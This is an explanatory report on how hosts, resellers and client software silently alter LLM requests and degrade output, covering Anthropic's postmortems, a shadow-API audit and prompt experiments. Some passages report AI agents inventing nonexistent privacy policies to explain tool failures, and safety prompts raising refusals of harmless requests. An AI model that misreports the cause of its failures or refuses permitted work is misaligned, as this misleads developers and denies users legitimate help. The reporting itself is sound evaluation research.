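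A host that forwards a client's messages unchanged may get worse results than one that edits them. In requests to Kimi K2, the identifier of each earlier tool call should follow a fixed pattern, such as `functions.search:0`. If the history contains identifiers in another style, the model may copy them and produce calls that the software can't read. Moonshot's API, the reference endpoint, renames them all before the model runs, and the company recommends that other hosts do the same.

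Settings are only one possible cause of a poor score on such a test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes using the verifier to debug K2 on vLLM, recommends copies of the model with updated chat templates. A poor score gives a customer reason to be careful with a host, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

Moonshot replaced the test in 2026 with the broader Kimi Vendor Verifier, released alongside Kimi K2.6. It first checks whether the host correctly enforces the limits on temperature, top-p and other parameters, and the host must pass every check before the benchmarks start. The benchmarks cover reading text in images, other visual tasks, long mathematical answers, tool calls and software engineering, though Moonshot has not published the software engineering benchmark. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts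 early access to new models for testing and plans to keep a public leaderboard.

Checking the parameters first is a sensible change, because one request can show whether a host rejects a temperature of 0.7 when it is supposed to, while detecting the same fault from tool calls could take thousands. The original tool-calling test remains useful, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* has adapted it for a general evaluation framework that customers can run themselves. Willison notes that OpenAI also added a compatibility test to the gpt-oss repository after the uneven launch.

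### Returning an error or carrying on

LiteLLM offers to drop unsupported settings so that the same code can run with different providers, which is useful. If the railway's usual host goes down and the backup doesn't support top-k, passengers would much rather get an answer drawn from a slightly wider choice of words than an error page. Hosts also often add new settings, and a strict client would have to keep track of them.

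*OpenAI-compat API rejects reasoning_effort="minimal" for Gemini 3 Flash* describes a developer who used an effort level that Google's documentation appeared to support. The API rejected it and listed the four levels it would accept. The developer had to ask whether the documentation or the error message was right, but knew about the problem from the first request. Azure's customers got no such warning, and the problem came to light when an outside company ran a mathematics exam 32 times on every host and compared the results.

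Ignoring a setting is reasonable when the client would accept an answer without it. But a researcher measuring a model at a given temperature needs that temperature to be used, and a program that can only read structured data needs output in that format. In these cases, an answer produced with the wrong setting is worse than no answer, because it may end up in a published table or a customer's account before anyone notices.

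A host could also run the request and list the ignored settings in the response. The railway's passengers would get their answer, and its developers would see that top-k had no effect. Software can report the name of a field it doesn't recognise, so such a list would have exposed the Azure fault immediately. The list would not reveal when a host recognises a setting but applies it wrongly, as Anthropic did for a time in 2025 because of a fault in top-k.

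Without such a list, the default matters more. LiteLLM's seems better for most developers, because anyone who turns on dropping knows that settings may be dropped. OpenRouter has more reason to be tolerant, because it switches between hosts to keep requests running, and strict rules would leave it with fewer hosts. But it already avoids hosts that would ignore verbosity when it can. Reasoning effort deserves at least the same treatment, since losing it meant four fewer correct answers out of 30 for Azure's customers.

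## Anthropic's published accounts of degraded output in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft explained the Azure fault in a sentence or two, and customers usually get less. Anthropic has twice published a full engineering postmortem, each time after weeks of complaints about Claude. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's servers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant. In both cases, users had noticed a decline that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

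### Three server faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon Trainium, Nvidia GPU and Google TPU chips. It sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In August 2025, three faults appeared in this serving system and overlapped for about a week.

The earliest was a routing error that began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers it was preparing for a context window of one million tokens. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more there, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and to Bedrock by 18 September.

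Those percentages understate the error for some users. According to Anthropic, about 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If a router misdirects 0.8% of messages at random, a user has about a 30% chance of having at least one misdirected after sending about 44 messages. At 16%, the user reaches that chance after two messages. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Lockwood writes in notes on Anthropic's systems that sessions are kept on one server so that it can reuse its cached work.

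Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that the servers ran a differently trained model. A reader called cyanf, in a discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), suspected that the servers compressed or discarded some of the stored computations for earlier tokens, which would mean the same model was running under different conditions.

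The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question could have a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests affected. Willison (2025) mentions an earlier notice about a 56.5-hour fault in the two Opus models, which is probably this one.

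### How Claude lost its most likely word

The third fault was in top-k and stemmed from an older problem. Claude's software normally uses a top-p of 0.99 or 0.999. To find the tokens that qualify, it has to sort probabilities spread over many chips. An exact sort used to be slow on TPUs, so Anthropic used an approximate top-k, which is faster and should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

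In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits, so the same probability could be rounded in one step and not in another. In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.4012, which a 16-bit number rounds to about 0.4004. If one step records the maximum as 0.4012 and another compares the rounded probabilities with it, no token reaches the maximum.

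Anthropic initially added a workaround for the rounding problem. In August 2025 it fixed the problem itself and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations.

In the railway example, the three candidate words have probabilities of 77.1%, 18.5% and 4.4% at a temperature of 0.7. If the software loses the top word and rescales the rest, the second word's probability rises to 81% and the third's to 19%. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help, because at zero the model would choose the second word every time.

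Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September, about ten days after the fault began. The postmortem gives the start date as both 25 and 26 August. After user reports that fitted the same pattern, Anthropic reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the fault there. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests was affected for any of the three models.

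Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use. It warned that the change may slightly affect how tokens near the top-p cutoff are handled, so a few users might want to adjust their top-p setting.

Anthropic doesn't describe any change to the text of a request in these three cases. Two of the faults changed the conditions under which the model ran. The routing error sent requests to servers configured for other requests, and in the top-k fault the client's sampling parameters arrived intact but the software didn't apply them correctly. The corruption fault changed only the output, because the prompt and settings were right but the computed probabilities were wrong. An error such as a stray Thai word could still affect the rest of the answer, because a model continues from what it has already written.

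### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code builds requests from a programmer's instructions and sends them to Anthropic's API. In March and April 2026 Anthropic changed how Claude Code built these requests, and the changes match the three kinds of mutation (added prompt text, dropped context and altered settings).

| Change | Kind | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Changed setting | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
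| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | Dropped context | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | Added text | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort did slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog inside the product. When users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the higher default.

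Many people who stayed on medium effort may have lost nothing. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran a coding task and a set of mathematics problems three times each at low, medium and high effort on one mid-tier model. All 18 runs got full marks, and high effort only took longer. The tasks were small, and Saxton points out that the results don't show whether effort matters for long, hard work, where the complaints came from.

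The second change was supposed to save users money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that later responses can draw on the reasons for each edit. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the conversation would no longer be in the API's cache, and the API would have to process all of it again. Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning once at that point to shorten the resumed request.

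Because of a bug, Claude Code then told the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning in every later request of the session. For example, Claude might work out that it must not edit a certain file because another program depends on it, and the programmer might then go to lunch. When they return, the record of the edits is still there but the reason for avoiding that file is gone, so Claude may change it. A message sent while Claude was using a tool could even remove the reasoning from the step in progress.

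The bug also made sessions more expensive, because removing reasoning from the history each time kept the API from reusing its cached work. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly.

Anthropic added the text because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. Anthropic told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing one line of the system prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is the only loss in quality that Anthropic quantifies in either postmortem. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say whether 3% means percentage points. Some loss is not surprising, since Anthropic says this wordiness makes the model "smarter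 on hard problems".

Anthropic says "the API was not impacted" by these changes. If that is right, none of them was a silent request mutation in the strict sense, because Claude Code was the client and the API processed its requests as sent. A developer who called the API directly with their own prompt should have seen no difference. But a programmer using Claude Code, like a gateway's customer, doesn't write the final request. The problems also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so products that relied on it could have given worse answers too.

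### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. When the routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, it could have lowered an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points. Most misrouted requests probably didn't fail, so the drop would have been smaller. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An agent that writes a line of broken code can run it, read the error and correct it, and a benchmark then counts the task as solved.

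A test also has to run under the conditions that cause the fault. Anthropic was not continuously running quality evaluations on its production systems, where the routing error occurred. The top-k fault depended on which operations ran just before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which automated tests rarely include. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of testing and use by Anthropic's own staff. Some staff used different builds from the public, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

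A drop of three percentage points is hard to measure even under the right conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of $\delta$ in a pass rate of $p$, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

independent attempts before the change and the same number after it. For a pass rate of 60% and a drop of three points, that is about 4,200 each time.

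Outsiders usually run far fewer tests. In January 2026 a public benchmark that tested Claude Code every day appeared to show a decline, and a member of the Claude Code team confirmed on Hacker News that a fault had been introduced on 26 January and rolled back two days later. A SWE-bench co-author, whose task set the benchmark drew on, replied that the benchmark ran only 50 programming tasks once a day and that running 300 tasks five or ten times a day would be better. At a 60% pass rate, one run of 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points, while ten runs of 300 reduce it to less than one. Most of the benchmark's daily changes were therefore probably noise, although it did detect a real fault.

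### What users noticed, and why they disagreed

The Decoder reports that by late August 2025, developers were sharing examples of worse code and broken or contradictory answers. Some suspected Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the model. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) linked the decline to the tighter usage limits that took effect on 28 August and suggested that Anthropic might have lowered quality to manage load. Anthropic denied this on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and again in the postmortem.

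In spring 2026, users complained about Claude's behaviour over longer tasks. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that heavy users found Claude ignoring instructions, taking inappropriate shortcuts and making more mistakes in complex work. One user on Hacker News blamed Anthropic's changes to the software around the model and to its hidden prompt, and thought the company wanted to limit its heaviest users. In the postmortem, Anthropic also attributes the problems to such changes, but gives other reasons for making them.

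Users disagreed about whether anything was wrong because their experiences differed. In 2025, a Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's own platform could have requests sent to the wrong server for an afternoon, while a Vertex AI customer had a less than 0.0004% chance of a misrouted request. On Bedrock, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%. In 2026, users who had manually chosen high effort would not have noticed the new default, and those who never left a session idle would not have triggered the bug. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three Claude Code problems was active between 10 and 16 April, except perhaps for people running an old version. Fortune published its article in the middle of that period.

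Random variation also made degraded output harder to identify. One Hacker News user repeated a task several times with the same settings, got results ranging from good to useless, and suggested that some of the perceived decline was bad luck. Another replied that the models had always been random, so randomness couldn't explain why people had started complaining recently. That is a fair answer if complaints increase, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular bad result. For example, the 2025 complaint about usage limits describes Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document. This doesn't resemble the stray characters and syntax errors Anthropic reported for that model, and may have been an undiscovered fault or an ordinary failure.

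Some users produced better evidence. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. An audit like this can show a gradual change that a single conversation would not. Rentier Digital notes that Anthropic disputed some of Laurenzo's interpretations. Laurenzo also measured a decline in the depth of reasoning. Anthropic's change to the display of reasoning might have affected what the saved files contained, but it less easily explains the shift in tool use.

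Complaints were still essential in both investigations. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the bad answers. Anthropic says that user feedback and posts with specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the Claude Code problems. A report of a Thai word in an English answer is more useful than "Claude feels worse this week", because the Thai word would hardly ever appear by chance, while the general complaint could describe any of the six problems or none of them.

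People also complain when a company can find nothing wrong. After similar reports about Claude 3, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said in a statement quoted by Willison that the model file had never changed, every server ran the same software and the temperature was the same as at launch. That may have been a complete answer in 2024, but the later faults show that a good model can give bad answers if the software around it fails, so an unchanged model file is not enough to reassure a customer.

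### Product decisions and accidents

The three faults of 2025 and the repeated loss of reasoning in Claude Code were accidents. The lower default effort, the instruction to be brief and the plan to clear old reasoning once after an hour were product decisions. A user on Hacker News objected even to the planned clearing, arguing that Claude Code should have shown the cost of resuming with the full history and let the user choose.

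Whether a change was an accident or a product decision affects what a client can reasonably expect from Anthropic, but it doesn't help the client decide whether to trust an answer. Failing code is equally bad whether Claude lost its earlier reasoning or Anthropic told it to write less. Anthropic could not have announced an accident it didn't know about, but it knew about each product decision on the day it shipped. The postmortem mentions telling users at the time only for the change in effort.

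In its April postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models", although it had deliberately chosen a default setting that gave slightly less intelligent answers in its own tests. The sentence is defensible because the model was the same, users could change the setting and many people prefer a faster answer. But a user could easily take it to mean that Anthropic never knowingly accepts worse answers, which was untrue in March and became plainly untrue in June, when Anthropic announced the invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5.

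### What Anthropic promised to do

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its production systems and faster tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It said it had already added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate top-k. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) and thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations. A unit test could check directly that top-k never drops the most likely token, which is much easier than inferring the fault from benchmark scores. But this fault appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations, so a test of top-k alone might have missed it.

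Seven months later, Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The new problems were in Claude Code, and the checks Anthropic had promised were mainly for its servers, so the failure doesn't mean it broke those promises. But it suggests that Anthropic had applied the lesson less thoroughly to its products than to its infrastructure.

In April 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence. The company was improving its automated code reviewer as well. When it tested the reviewer on the code that had caused the reasoning bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus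 4.6 did not find it.

Customers could see some of the remedies. Anthropic restored the higher effort level, removed the brevity instruction and reset every subscriber's usage limits on the day it published the postmortem. The public has much less evidence about the internal promises. A customer can't see how many employees use the public build or which evaluations Anthropic ran before it last edited the prompt.

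## Unofficial resellers whose answers differ from the official API

A shadow API is an unofficial reseller of a proprietary model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, that doesn't disclose where it sends requests. People use these services when the official one doesn't serve their country, won't accept their payment method or costs too much. If they get bad answers, they are much less likely to get an explanation than Anthropic's customers, who eventually received one.

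In March 2026, researchers at CISPA, the research centre behind AgentProv, published an audit of shadow APIs and later revised it. They found 17 of these services in 187 academic papers. Only two of the 17 named a legal entity, and payments to the other 15 went to individuals.

Between September and December 2025, the auditors tested three popular resellers in depth, which they call A, E and H. H is a registered company, while individuals run A and E. E draws on more than 54 upstream providers and labels some of them as being of undisclosed origin or reduced capability. The auditors bought only the versions that E labelled as official, so its other versions may well be worse.

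### How LLMmap identifies a model

Asking a model for its name is unreliable, because many models were trained on other models' output and give the wrong name. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that SOLAR 10.7B identified itself as GPT-3 and Phi-3 Mini identified itself as GPT-4. Their tool, which the auditors used, identifies a model from its answers to eight fixed queries. Some ask who created the model or when its training data ends. Others ask an ethical question, mix several languages or make a request that the model should refuse. The refusals help identify the model because their wording differs between models.

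LLMmap turns each query and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines the eight lists into one signature, $u$. The tool compares this with a stored signature $s_v$ for every known model $v$ and picks the closest:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_v \frac{u \cdot s_v}{\|u\|\,\|s_v\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two signatures point in the same direction.

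Pasquini and colleagues designed the tool to ignore changes to the request. They trained it to give each of 42 models a similar signature every time, across 75 configurations with different system prompts, temperatures and other additions. With unfamiliar configurations, it identified 91% of the models correctly. The figure fell to 81% for models whose signatures they added after training. A simpler version that only chooses among the 42 known models reached 95%.

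A matching fingerprint is decent evidence that the reseller runs the advertised model, but weak evidence that the model received the customer's request intact. The fingerprinting queries are short and easy, so they would probably not reveal a small context limit or a lower reasoning effort.

### Eleven mismatches among 24 endpoints

The auditors tested eight models at each of the three resellers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) had an LLMmap fingerprint closer to another model's than to the advertised model's. In a controlled test where the auditors knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of samples from the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, 24 endpoints running the advertised models would produce less than one mismatch on average, so random error can't explain 11.

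Changed requests might explain some of the differences. The controlled test covered the right model and three kinds of substitution, but not the right model with an altered prompt or setting. In the AgentProv experiments, a new system message sometimes made an adapted version of LLMmap give a wrong result.

Some of the matches are also hard to believe. DeepSeek-Chat at reseller H had the fingerprint of Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model. Yet on 1,273 medical questions, H's version and the official one were both right or both wrong 94% of the time. A much smaller model would be very unlikely to match the official one so closely. GPT-5 at resellers A and E resembled GLM-4-9B, another small model, but the auditors report only a moderate drop in its score on the AIME mathematics exam. In these cases, an added prompt or a changed setting could have made the classifier misidentify the model, or the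 resellers may have switched suppliers between tests.

The Gemini 2.0 Flash endpoints at resellers A and E matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model for which Google charges three times as much for input and six times as much for output. E sold the older model for less than Google did, so it had little reason to supply the more expensive one. The 45.83% figure seems a fair measure of the share of endpoints that behaved unlike the official ones, but it probably overstates the share that ran a different model.

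The audit also found a probable case of a dropped setting. The auditors could not set a temperature for GPT-5 on OpenAI's own API, but all three resellers accepted a temperature of zero. The fingerprint at H matched GPT-5. If H was forwarding requests to the real model, something along the way must have removed the temperature setting.

### The same collapse at three resellers

Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose fingerprint matched at all three resellers, produced the strangest result. The auditors tested it on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and on a 571-question part of LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first run, calculated from the audit's counts.

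| Model and test | Official | A | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MedQA | 83.8 | 36.9 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LegalBench | 77.2 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, MedQA | 78.9 | 79.9 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, LegalBench | 75.0 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, MedQA | 73.2 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, LegalBench | 79.0 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

Gemini's scores fell by about 47 points on MedQA and by 40 to 43 on LegalBench, while GPT-5 mini's barely changed at the same resellers. Price did not predict quality. Reseller H charged 9% more than Google for Gemini 2.5 Flash and did as badly as A, which charged less than a third of Google's price for input.

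Answers from resellers A and H also matched the official API's on 49.65% of MedQA questions, and answers from E matched on 49.57%. Three unrelated faults would be unlikely to produce such similar numbers. The resellers may have bought access from the same supplier, or something in the test requests may have caused the same failure at all three.

### Looking for the cause

Switching off reasoning is an obvious possible cause because it saves money, but it should lower accuracy most in mathematics and science. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) shows accuracy on the AIME and GPQA Diamond rising as the model gets a larger reasoning budget. Reasoning matters much less for medical and legal questions. In Vals AI's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (Nonthinking) evaluated on most benchmarks* (2025), a preview version did 1% better on LegalBench without reasoning than with it. In *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol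 to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures of ChatGPT*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.5% on a German medical exam at an average of 1.6 seconds per question, which leaves little time for reasoning. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, GPT-5.2 gained only 2.4 points from reasoning on a British medical exam.

The audit's appendices also contain evidence against this explanation. On the AIME, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Flash's token counts was 16,489 at A, 6,124 at E and 14,164 at H, compared with 8,175 at Google. Spreads that wide are possible only if each reseller returned some responses of more than 10,000 tokens, so the model was evidently reasoning at length, at least on that exam.

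Those long responses also rule out a low output limit on the AIME, but the medical and legal tests could have had one. If so, Gemini's reasoning might have used up the limit before the model wrote its answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a similar case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a reasoning budget of 256 tokens, stopped partway through its reasoning and declined to answer.

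An output limit would leave many answers blank or unfinished and the rest normal. The counts fit this fairly well. Of the 1,067 MedQA questions that the official model got right, each reseller's version got about 42% right. On LegalBench, the share was between 41% and 45%. If the remaining answers were normal, more than half must have been missing or unreadable to the scoring program. But GPT-5 mini also reasons before it answers, and it didn't show this problem. A limit would have to apply only to Gemini, or be high enough for GPT-5 mini's reasoning but too low for Gemini's.

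Added text could lower scores as much. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74.4% on MedQA when the prompt asked for a ranked list of answers, but 27.9% when it also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Scoring the same ranked lists another way also lowered the result, from 74.4% to 25.8%. A reseller or its supplier could also have told the model not to give medical or legal advice, which would affect exactly these two subjects. Either instruction should raise the input token count, and the second should produce refusals that anyone reading the answers would notice.

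A cheaper variant of the model is a poor explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the obvious candidate, scored only about ten points below Flash on the same ranked-list test. A weaker variant should also have done worse at mathematics, but model equality testing (MET), which the AgentProv experiments also used, found no significant difference between any of the three resellers and the official API on the AIME.

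Getting the same result at three resellers makes a fingerprinting error a less likely explanation. If the test has a 5% chance of missing a substitution, three independent misses would happen about once in 8,000 tries, although a single mistake could cause all three if the resellers share a supplier. The match at A was also weaker than the other two. Its fingerprint was 30% further from the stored signature than the official model's was, and the auditors recommend flagging anything more than 20% further away. E and H were within that limit.

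The test setup may have contributed to the gap. The official model scored 83.8%, well below the 91.0% in Vals AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview (Thinking)*. The two tests used different versions of the model, but the difference suggests that the auditors' prompt or scoring may have lowered the score even on Google's API. The auditors also included a seed in their requests to the resellers but not in those to Google, so the requests weren't identical, though a seed shouldn't lower the score by 47 points.

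The auditors suggest wrong settings, a truncated context or hidden changes to the prompt, but say they cannot establish the cause. Missing or unreadable answers seem the most likely immediate cause of the low scores, whether they came from an output limit or added text. The raw responses would largely settle this, because blank answers, refusals and confident mistakes are easy to tell apart.

### Safety scores that moved both ways

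The auditors also sent harmful requests through the resellers and scored how harmful the answers were. In one test of GPT-5 mini, reseller A scored 0.05, five times the official API's 0.01, though both scores are low. In another test of the same model, all three resellers scored well below the official API.

Gemini 2.5 Flash looked safer at every reseller. In the test where the official model did worst, it scored 0.95 and the resellers scored about 0.82, where higher is worse. This could have the same cause as the low exam scores, since a blank or unfinished answer contains little harmful content. An added safety instruction or an output filter would also make the model look safer. DeepSeek-Chat's results were closer to the official ones, but H produced more harmful content in one test.

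A published safety score from a reseller may therefore be too high or too low, and no general correction exists. Suppose a researcher tests a new defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash through a reseller, gets 0.82 and compares this with a published official score of 0.95. The lower score makes the defence appear to work, but the reseller's version would have scored about 0.82 without it. A developer who relied on that result could add the defence to a product that uses Google's own API and get no protection from it.

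Comparing methods through a single reseller is safer, because a constant fault affects both methods. But a limit on output length could still favour the method that gives shorter answers, and the reseller might change suppliers during the experiment.

### What happens to the 187 papers

The audit doesn't show that the 187 papers are wrong. Some may have used a shadow API for a minor step, or bought a model that worked properly. The auditors assume that 30% would need new experiments and estimate the cost at $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. The 30% is a guess based loosely on the share of endpoints that failed fingerprinting, which doesn't measure how many papers were affected. The three resellers are a small sample of a fast-changing market, so their failure rate may not hold for the other 14 or for other months.

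The damage may extend beyond those papers, since the auditors counted nearly 6,000 later works that cite them. A reader who sees "Gemini 2.5 Flash, 37%" in a results table would naturally blame Google's model.

The auditors advise researchers to use official APIs. For those who can't, they recommend checking the fingerprint and the distribution of outputs, running a benchmark at least three times and verifying who operates the service. They also want papers to give the endpoint's full address, the claimed model version and the date of access. These precautions are sensible, but the benchmark check only flags scores that vary by more than five points between runs, so a reseller that got 37% on MedQA every time would pass. Comparing even 100 answers with the official API's would have exposed the problem with Gemini.

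Such a comparison is harder for work that is already published. Four of the 17 services had shut down by the time the auditors wrote their paper, and a service that is still running may have changed suppliers since the original experiment.

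## Experiments that change only the request

The auditors could not explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 47 points at three resellers, because any of the model, the prompt and the settings might have differed from Google's. An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the model fixed, changing one part of the request and comparing the answers. Most researchers who do this are studying how to write prompts or how far to trust benchmarks, and few are studying hosts. But an added sentence has the same effect whether a developer or a gateway added it, so their results also show what a silent change can do.

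### Added instructions

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, told six commercial models who the user was and asked for descriptions of 50 demographic groups. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The user's identity, such as "socialist", appeared either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. A separate program scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each group $j$, the researchers measured how much the score depended on the audience $i$:

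$$B_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij}$$

They then averaged this over all the groups. Putting the identity in the system prompt raised the average for five of the six models, by between 0.06 and 0.34, and left it almost unchanged for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of perpetuating inequality. When the user's message gave this identity instead, the model described centrists as people who draw ideas from both left and right.

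The prompts also differed in content. The user's message said only "I am" and the identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that followed this instruction would probably write more partisan descriptions wherever the instruction appeared. The experiment shows that a sentence or two in the system prompt can bias an answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position.

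The researchers also asked the models to rank cases in 40 scenarios, such as four patients waiting for an organ transplant. The user's identity had nothing to do with the patients, but for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating it in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message.

A host is more likely to add a safety instruction than a statement of the user's politics. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on the same requests with eight kinds of system prompt. One kind was an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and another was an instruction to answer directly where possible. The open-weight models each received 850 harmful and harmless requests under every prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost more to run and received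 only 28 to 30 each, so their results are rough.

If a model refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

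where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed $c$, which averaged 0.55 with instructions to answer and 0.30 with instructions to refuse. It was lower with instructions to refuse in all 13 models. The changes in $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a typical $d'$ of 2.37, the change in $c$ would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. A host that adds an instruction to refuse therefore makes the model more cautious, but hardly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures, which depend on labels from a small language model that agreed with a human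 on only 72 of 105 responses.

Safety wording can also change the false explanation a model gives for a failure. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes agents whose tools fail. The models tended to invent a "no data" result under a neutral system prompt, but when safety language was added, all four more often blamed a policy that didn't exist, such as a privacy rule covering a medical record. The test with safety language produced only 15 of these refusals, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a developer who received such a refusal might well look for the rule and never find the broken tool.

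Added text seems to matter less for questions with a right answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) found that chat apps scored 3.4 points lower on average than the matching APIs. To test whether hidden system prompts explained the difference, the researchers added publicly circulated versions of these prompts to API requests for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across nine benchmarks, the average gap, regardless of direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and individual scores could have changed even though the average gap barely did.

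The added prompts did make the answers less consistent. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 97.2% of the time without an added prompt and 95.4% of the time with one. Disagreements therefore rose from 2.8% to 4.6%, an increase of nearly two thirds.

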